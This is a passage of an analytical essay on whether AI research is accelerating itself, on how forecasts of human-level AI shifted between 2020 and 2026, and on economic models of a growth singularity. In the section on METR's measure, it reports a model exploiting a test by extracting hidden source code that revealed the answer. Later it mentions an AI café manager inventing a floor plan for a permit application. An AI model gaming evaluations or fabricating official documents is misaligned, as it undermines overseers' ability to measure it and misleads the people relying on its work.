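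Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to answer. Davidson had argued that the growth rate has risen greatly over the past 10,000 years, so 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another increase. That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the possibility, but it doesn't show that another increase is likely or that machines improving machines would cause it.

### Figures from the AI companies

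AI companies use AI in their own research, so they can test part of the theory on themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees copied short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then began using agents that could write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude models now write 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company released its coding agent.

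The table gives other figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Measure | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8 times as much in mid-2026 as in 2024 | more code need not mean better AI |
| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, as judged by Anthropic staff | about 4 times as high | self-reported |
| Productivity with AI, as judged by technical workers in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times as high | self-reported |
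| AI research decisions in which Claude did better than people | 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 50% for models of 2025 | covers decisions, not whole projects |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding agents | up 100-fold in six months | starting share unknown |

Self-reports call for particular caution because people can badly misjudge how AI tools affect their speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used much weaker systems than those of 2026.

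Companies' spending is a less subjective measure. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI presumably expects some benefit from this spending, but the chart does not show how much faster its research advanced.

METR tried a more direct test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. The test used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and each further 1 per cent improvement took a person roughly 16 hours. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on the record of March 2026, but they made only small contributions.

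That contest was a demanding test because people had already found the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent in research to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it saves a lot of work at first and then runs out of fruit. An early jump in research productivity could therefore fade without a more capable agent.

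### The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether AI research could keep accelerating without more people or computers. They asked how much a more capable AI system raises research effort, and whether that extra effort improves the next system by at least as much.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The calculation has three parts:

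1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort should eventually double efficiency.
2. Doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.
3. For the process to sustain its own acceleration, those 4.5 points have to more than double research effort. This means a gain of about 15 per cent for each point.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made no difference to productivity at the start and multiplied it by four at the end, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms would then raise research effort by roughly half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 per cent is probably too high, because the fourfold gain is self-reported.

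They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating under its own power, although the feedback is getting stronger. But their threshold is very sensitive to the first step. The estimates they list for the annual improvement in algorithms range from 1.5 to 10 times. If research effort still triples each year and the other figures stay the same, the threshold changes as follows:

| Annual improvement in algorithms | Gain needed for each index point |
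|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. That estimate covers every stage of AI development, whereas some lower ones cover only the first stage of training. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again.

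The average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 17 per cent a point, above the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to rise as AI systems improve, so the average is a poor guide to what the next system will do.

In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data would help, because AI companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI agents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes insight into the automation of AI research its first priority.

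The calculation leaves out the money that better AI brings in, which companies can spend on more computers. It also treats AI development as a single process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that improvements shared between organisations can sustain acceleration across the industry even if no company could do so alone. A calculation based on one company's staff might therefore underestimate the feedback.

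There are also reasons to expect any acceleration to be brief. AI systems may speed up only the parts of research where they can check their results easily. If one part of a program can become at most twice as efficient, other parts will limit progress once automated work has achieved that gain, as in the example of the ten tasks. Testing new algorithms may also require more computers than companies can buy.

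Faster AI research does not necessarily speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most jobs require. They think the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near future. AI might then advance quickly in mathematics and programming but slowly in work where success is harder to measure, and most of the economy would gain little until the broad abilities caught up.

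## How forecasts of the date moved, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 the most detailed forecast available, Cotra's, put human-level AI at about 2050. By November 2026 several well-known forecasters expected machines to take over AI research within about a year, although an expert panel that spring had still given a median of 2050 for human-level AI. Much of the movement came from a change of method. Cotra estimated how much computation an AI system would need, while many later forecasters extrapolated the trend in the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete.

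### Pricing a training run

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, adapted Moravec's hardware method to the computation needed to train a human-level system, and asked when somebody could afford it. The event she dated was "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had four inputs:

1. With the algorithms of 2020, training would take between 10^24 and 10^41 operations.
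2. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years.
3. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of US output.
4. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.

The low end of the first range assumes that a machine learns as efficiently as a person. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 in about 32 years. The high end counts the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. Cotra put most of her weight on estimates between the two, based on how much data a brain-sized neural network would need. Her median date was about 2050.

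In 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, she moved it to about 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, and much less to events in the world.

By 2026, Cotra's fourth input, the rate of progress in algorithms, had clearly been the furthest off, while the others had held up fairly well. When she wrote, only one study of that progress existed. It found that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved every 16 months, and she rounded this to a slower rate. Later work on language models suggests that algorithms became about three times as efficient every year.

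At Cotra's rates, cheaper computing, bigger budgets and better algorithms together double the largest affordable training run 1.3 times a year. That makes 32 or 33 doublings between 2025 and 2050, ignoring the ceiling on budgets.

| Computation needed halves every | Doublings per year, all inputs | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Cotra's range) | 1.3 | 2050 |
| 16 months (the study she used) | 1.65 | 2045 |
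| 7.6 months (efficiency triples yearly) | 2.5 | 2038 |

Correcting this rate alone moves the date by about 12 years, which is close to Cotra's own revision, but the resulting date is still far from 2027. The first input is still a guess, and even at the fastest rate in the table, the two ends of its range give dates 23 years apart.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. A 16-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, regardless of how long the model itself works.

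In January METR (2026) enlarged its test to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the longer record, but about every four months since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records a guess that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already at about 12 hours, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring.

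To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a horizon H that would amount to human-level work. If the present horizon is h and it doubles every d months, the wait in months is

T = d × log₂(H/h)

The table starts from Mythos Preview in March 2026. Its time horizon was at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives about 4 hours at 80 per cent. In the table, a working year is 2,000 hours.

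| Task length required | 50% success, doubling every 4 months | 80% success, every 4 months | 50% success, every 7 months | 80% success, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | spring 2027 | end of 2027 | early 2028 | spring 2029 |
| One working year | mid-2028 | early 2029 | spring 2030 | mid-2031 |
| Three working years | early 2029 | autumn 2029 | early 2031 | spring 2032 |

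Every date in the table falls within about six years of the starting point. Demanding 80 per cent success adds only two doublings, and tripling the required length adds 1.6. Anyone who accepts the measure and expects the doublings to continue will therefore get an early date.

The required time horizon is still a matter of judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had required a three-year horizon at 80 per cent success. He cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and he shortened his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

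### What the measure misses

METR's tests have almost run out of tasks that are hard enough. Its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls values above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the tests can't show whether the doubling continued after the spring. Cheating is another problem. In June METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

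The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, adds that the people whose work METR times have never seen the code, and that an employee who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. He also cites METR's rule of thumb that, of the tasks at a model's 50 per cent horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle third, so a firm that had dismissed its staff would have no one to complete the last third.

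On 20 November METR published a broader test that includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse where judgement mattered. When METR asked the models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the tests useful.

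### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasters who have published at least two dates for roughly the same event, the point when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. But during 2025, Kokotajlo, his co-author Eli Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

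Wiblin traces the second reversal to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" and said it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. As far as Wiblin could tell, more training had made each step reliable enough for agents to finish longer jobs, though researchers had made no progress on the missing abilities sceptics had named, such as learning continuously from experience.

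Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be five to ten years away. By May he suggested about 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, which makes his dates harder to read as pure forecasts.

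The forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, moved later in 2025 along with the others but did not move with them to the late 2020s. In July 2026, the median date for the first general AI system was still October 2032.

The largest revisions came in November, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks at the company, METR staff estimated that its models' scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

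Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4 per cent. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that such an acceleration would require AI to make researchers about ten times as fast, and argued that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

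Outsiders can't properly check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The figure of 1.9 covers only Anthropic, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but that does not rule out other inputs.

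Lifland and colleagues used several methods and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Current forecasts and the events they date

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. It ran its latest AGI survey in April and May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10-per-cent professional at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost.

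Erdil and Besiroglu take explosive growth seriously, but in an April 2025 podcast they predicted that AI able to replace remote workers would arrive in 2045 or later.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
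| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a Turing test, a maths exam and other tests, and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: one system passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
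| Erdil and Besiroglu, April 2025 | AI can replace remote workers | 2045 or later |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, by the institute's definition | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by the institute's definition | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates in the last two rows apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median chance of that was 80 per cent, so their date of 2050 implies about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by that year. The panel as a whole therefore probably puts an even chance somewhat later than 2050.

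The dates differ partly because the forecasts define the event differently. Machines might take over AI research years before they could do most office work, and Metaculus's later date requires a robot as well as a program. But the second event that Lifland and colleagues forecast is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, and their date is still about two decades earlier. Part of that gap may exist because the institute ran its survey before the November report.

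Forecasts that don't define their terms are harder to compare. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly.

### From benchmarks to jobs

The most important disagreement is about whether success on tests carries over to real work. Naam examined the figures OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own research. He found that AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 per cent success. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

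If task lengths double every four months, a 33-fold gap delays the forecast by only 20 months. But Naam also argues that real-world task lengths at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which would mean the gap is widening.

Progress looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour research tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones. Together with Naam's figures, this suggests that AI's ability to sometimes complete long tasks is improving faster than its reliability on short ones. The choice between a 50 and an 80 per cent success threshold may therefore affect the apparent speed of progress as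 well as the starting point. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so part of either trend could come from a change in the tasks.

Epoch AI tried six models on its own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the organisation's standard for an employee, although two of them lead its index of AI capabilities.

Wiblin describes a similar contrast. On well-defined office tasks, graders preferred a human professional's work to that of Claude Fable 5 less than 5 per cent of the time, though the graders were themselves AI systems. On a benchmark of month-long office projects, the same model met every requirement in only about 3 per cent of projects. An AI manager of a real café in Stockholm found an electricity supplier and managed the staff tolerably well, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application.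 The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though most new cafés fail under human managers too.

These systems used to fail much more badly at messy work, so they are improving at it. Wiblin points out that nobody has a common scale for messy and well-defined tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap in performance between them is shrinking. Someone who thinks it is shrinking can accept the METR trend with little adjustment, while someone who thinks it is growing has good reason to expect the singularity to be decades away.

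### Money, chips and past mistakes

Continued progress also depends on investment. Wiblin estimated in July that the industry would spend about $600 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, and would need about as much revenue every year to earn a good return. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. Demand seems real, because the cost of renting a 2022 chip had risen by 50 per cent since December. But the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only about 20 per cent a year.

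*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for a different reason. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computation they spent on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Once that share is large, it can't keep growing at the same rate. If the doubling time returned from four months to seven, a one-year horizon at 50 per cent success would arrive in 2030 instead of 2028. Progress would have to come much closer to a halt to delay that date by decades.

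Armstrong and Sotala found that past forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record, which is a reason to distrust any precise date. Recent forecasts, however, have mostly erred by underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This weakens the case for deferring to the superforecasters' date of 2047, but predicting test scores a year ahead is a different skill from predicting when machines will be able to do whole jobs.

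It is also somewhat suspicious that the forecasts moved together. FutureSearch observes that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Most of these forecasters moved their dates later when new models disappointed people and earlier when new models impressed them, which suggests that they gave too much weight to the latest release. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as part of a small world, and the METR report was the most influential new evidence behind their warnings. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

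People who take the report seriously still disagree about how far to move their forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### A date a century away

Hanson's estimate of at least a century assumed that progress would continue slowly and steadily. The evidence of 2025 and 2026 counts heavily against that assumption. METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours in early 2026. Reaching a one-year horizon at 50 per cent success takes about seven more doublings. If that took until 2126, each doubling would have to take 14 years instead of four to seven months. Even starting from Naam's figure of 16 minutes at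 80 per cent success, each doubling would have to take nearly eight years.

Hanson based his later date of 2150 on AI's small and slowly rising share of income. That share is still small, at $200 billion, or less than 0.2 per cent of world output. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700 per cent in the first half of 2026, so the share is no longer rising slowly.

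A defender of a distant date can reply that these trends mostly describe computer work with results that are easy to check. Hanson's date of 2150 covers every intellectual domain, and the AI Impacts question about every occupation also includes physical work. If judgement improves by a separate and much slower process, the doubling of task lengths is weak evidence of when machines will acquire it. METR's November results on judgement are consistent with this, but they cover a single moment, so they can't show how fast the models are improving. The expert panel also gave about a 20 per cent chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100.

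Anyone defending a forecast of a century now has to identify an ability that jobs require and that will take generations to build. Continuous learning is a plausible candidate. Sceptics said in 2025 that agents would need it before they could do significant jobs. Agents then became useful to programmers without it, though they still can't do most jobs in full.

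## Looking for the speed-up in the economy, 2015 to 2026

Scores on AI tests can't show whether the economy has started to double faster. Economists have looked for early signs in figures for output, incomes, investment and interest rates. They have also estimated how fast growth might become if AI keeps improving.

### Nordhaus's model

Cheap computing does not by itself make an economy grow faster. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2017) pointed out that people can't eat what an iPhone produces, and that every good or service also needs labour, energy or materials. He first circulated the paper in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2021.

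In his model, growth depends on how easily firms can use computing in place of other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. The table shows what happens if the price of computing halves relative to wages.

| Elasticity | Computing used, relative to labour | Spending on computing, relative to labour |
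|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 1.25 | up 138% | up 19% |

If the elasticity is below 1, computing takes a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper, and the shortage of labour ends up limiting growth. If it is above 1, computing takes a growing share until nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Output is then close to

Y = cAK

where K is the stock of information capital (computers, software and the like), A is its productivity and c is a constant. If A grows at a rate h and the economy invests a share s of its output, then, ignoring wear and tear,

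growth rate of Y = h + scA

The growth rate keeps rising because A keeps growing. Output therefore grows faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite because A is finite at every date.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital whose productivity rose by 10 per cent a year. Growth became enormous after about 70 years. By year 80, workers were becoming peripheral in the sense that labour's share of income was heading for zero, but their wages were rising by 200 per cent a year.

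### Six tests on the US economy

Nordhaus derived several signs that such a process had begun and looked for them in American data. He added a sixth test in case official statistics were missing the effects of information technology.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 1, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
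| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Rising, although the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive |
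| Productivity speeds up in industries that use information technology | No broad rise | Negative |

He counted growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity, which means a doubling time of less than four years. In his simulation, growth passed that rate when capital's share of income reached about 80 per cent. At the recent pace, the US would reach that share in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar level. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

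The negative result for productivity is the most persuasive, because the model mainly predicts faster productivity growth. The positive results are weaker than they look. Nordhaus noted that some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or faulty measurement, neither of which involves machines replacing people.

His date has the same weakness as Hanson's estimate from AI researchers, because it extends a slow trend in a straight line and so assumes that the speed-up won't happen. It also reflects how well past computers could replace workers. If machines became able to do most jobs, the elasticity would change.

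*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, accepted that this model fitted the data badly but said it was far from the only possible one. In Hanson's account, machines might overtake people in many jobs at about the same time. If so, the six tests could look normal until shortly before growth jumped. Nordhaus, by contrast, expected the displacement of workers to give plenty of warning.

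### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats the exercise every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. The update of 1 July 2026 found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

| Reading, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
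| Mild evidence | real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity; two measures of labour-free production; total energy use |
| Contradictory | none |

To grade an indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate how the indicator might have varied if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading higher than in 80 per cent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one higher than in 95 per cent counts as strong evidence.

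Six of the 12 indicators reached one of these grades, whereas two or three probably would have by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But the method deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, and both strong readings are continuations of old trends. Capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus examined it, long before the current AI systems existed. The indicators that measure growth directly are all neutral.

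The two measures of labour-free production are the closest to Hanson's argument about factories that build factories. They show how much of each dollar spent on a product pays for capital and how much pays for labour, across the whole supply chain. A capital share of 100 per cent would mean that machines could make the product, and everything needed to make it, without people. The capital share for electronics is flat or slightly falling.

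The researchers dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because a singularity could move that ratio in either direction. Firms might build many machines before output responds, which would raise the ratio, but each machine would eventually produce more, which would lower it. Nordhaus's negative result on this test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

### Growth forecasts under rapid AI progress

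The survey of economists that Davidson used in 2021 did not mention advanced AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to assume it. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts of US growth under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
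- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth.

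| Group | People | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The AI experts were 27 people from the industry and 25 who work on AI policy. Even at the 5.3 per cent growth they forecast for the rapid scenario, the economy would take 13 years to double. At the economists' 3.5 per cent, it would take 20 years. The typical AI expert put a 10 per cent chance on growth above 9.3 per cent in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, and at 9.3 per cent doubling would still take nearly eight years.

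These people were asked to assume most of the singularity forecast's first claim, that machines surpass human abilities, and most still rejected the second. The economists' reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the modest effect of earlier technologies on growth. Slow adoption alone can't easily explain the forecasts for 2045 to 2049, since firms would by then have had at least 15 years to use the machines. The forecasts make more sense if a few essential tasks still hold the economy back, which is possible in the scenario because AI surpasses people at most tasks, not all.

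The economists also expected most people to keep working. In the rapid scenario, they put the share of adults in the labour force at 55 per cent in 2050, down from 62 per cent now, and attributed about half of the fall to AI.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Better evidence about the date of human-level AI would therefore not resolve most of this disagreement. The sample is a weakness, though, because only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

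### Acemoglu's low estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is among the most sceptical. According to Karger and colleagues, he estimated in 2024 that realistic near-term use of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If world growth rose from 3 to 3.07 per cent, the economy's doubling time would shorten by about six months.

Estimates of this kind multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cuts costs by 15 per cent on tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy, productivity rises by 0.75 per cent, or about 0.075 percentage points a year over ten years.

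The main weakness of Acemoglu's estimate is its assumption about the share of tasks affected. He judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value or not yet possible to automate reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started instead from estimates of what GPT-4 could do and arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure. Any such estimate goes out of date if AI becomes able to do more tasks.

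But even 1.3 extra points would leave the world economy with a doubling time of about 16 years. Karger and colleagues observe that Acemoglu and the economists who take explosive growth seriously agree on much of the theory but apply it to very different machines. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable basis for doubting that AI like that of 2024 will cause a boom, but it is of little use for predicting the effects of machines that can do nearly every job.

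### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026 Anthropic published a model of the US economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Korinek, Jones and colleagues attached no probabilities to the model's three scenarios, which they said were not predictions. The table combines their results with details from Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) and Financial Express (*$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*).

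| Scenario | AI in 2030 | US output in 2030, at 2025 prices | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | does 4% of all tasks | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | can do half of knowledge work, but firms don't always use it | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | outperforms people at most knowledge work and does almost half of what they do today | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% higher |

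In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030, a rate at which output would double in about five years, or 60 months. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) gives four and a half years, which is roughly what continuous compounding at 15 per cent produces. Hanson's economy doubles in between a week and a month, so even his slowest case is about 60 times as fast as Anthropic's most extreme one. Growth of 15 per cent is below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent and the usual threshold of 30 per cent for explosive growth. The model stops in 2030, when output in the extreme scenario is about 44 per cent above its present level, short of doubling.

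Growth could exceed the extreme scenario, however. The model includes no advances in robotics, so AI affects only office and professional work. Tasks are also hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5. Research still depends on physical tasks, so AI's contribution to new ideas raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, and therefore can't produce the explosive growth that Korinek helped derive in the model with the 13 per cent threshold. The model represents self-improving AI only through an assumption about how quickly AI improves.

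In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, but the economy is 32 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Workers' total pay is therefore almost the same as it would have been without AI, and nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Compared with the same baseline, wages are 11.5 per cent lower in office and professional jobs and 34 per cent higher in other jobs. Nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed. Many people lose badly in this scenario, but human labour is still far from peripheral.

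### Jack Clark's claim that it has begun

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the extreme scenario in a lecture at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, he said that "the singularity is here" and that 2026 had brought convincing evidence of it.

His evidence was that AI systems had rapidly improved at solving hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology, and could now contribute to research. He expected a loop in which AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology, and better technology supports more capable AI.

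This is evidence for the forecast's first claim, about machine abilities, and for the start of a feedback loop in research, but not for faster economic growth. Clark, whose company sells the technology, expected science as a whole to accelerate "in the coming years". Financial Express reports that he admitted an output of $44 trillion sounded far-fetched and said that reaching it would take new industries and inventions.

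Clark's singularity also differs from Hanson's in what happens to people. He expects every scientist to become more important by supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts, whereas Hanson expects nearly all humans to retire.

### Why output may lag behind ability

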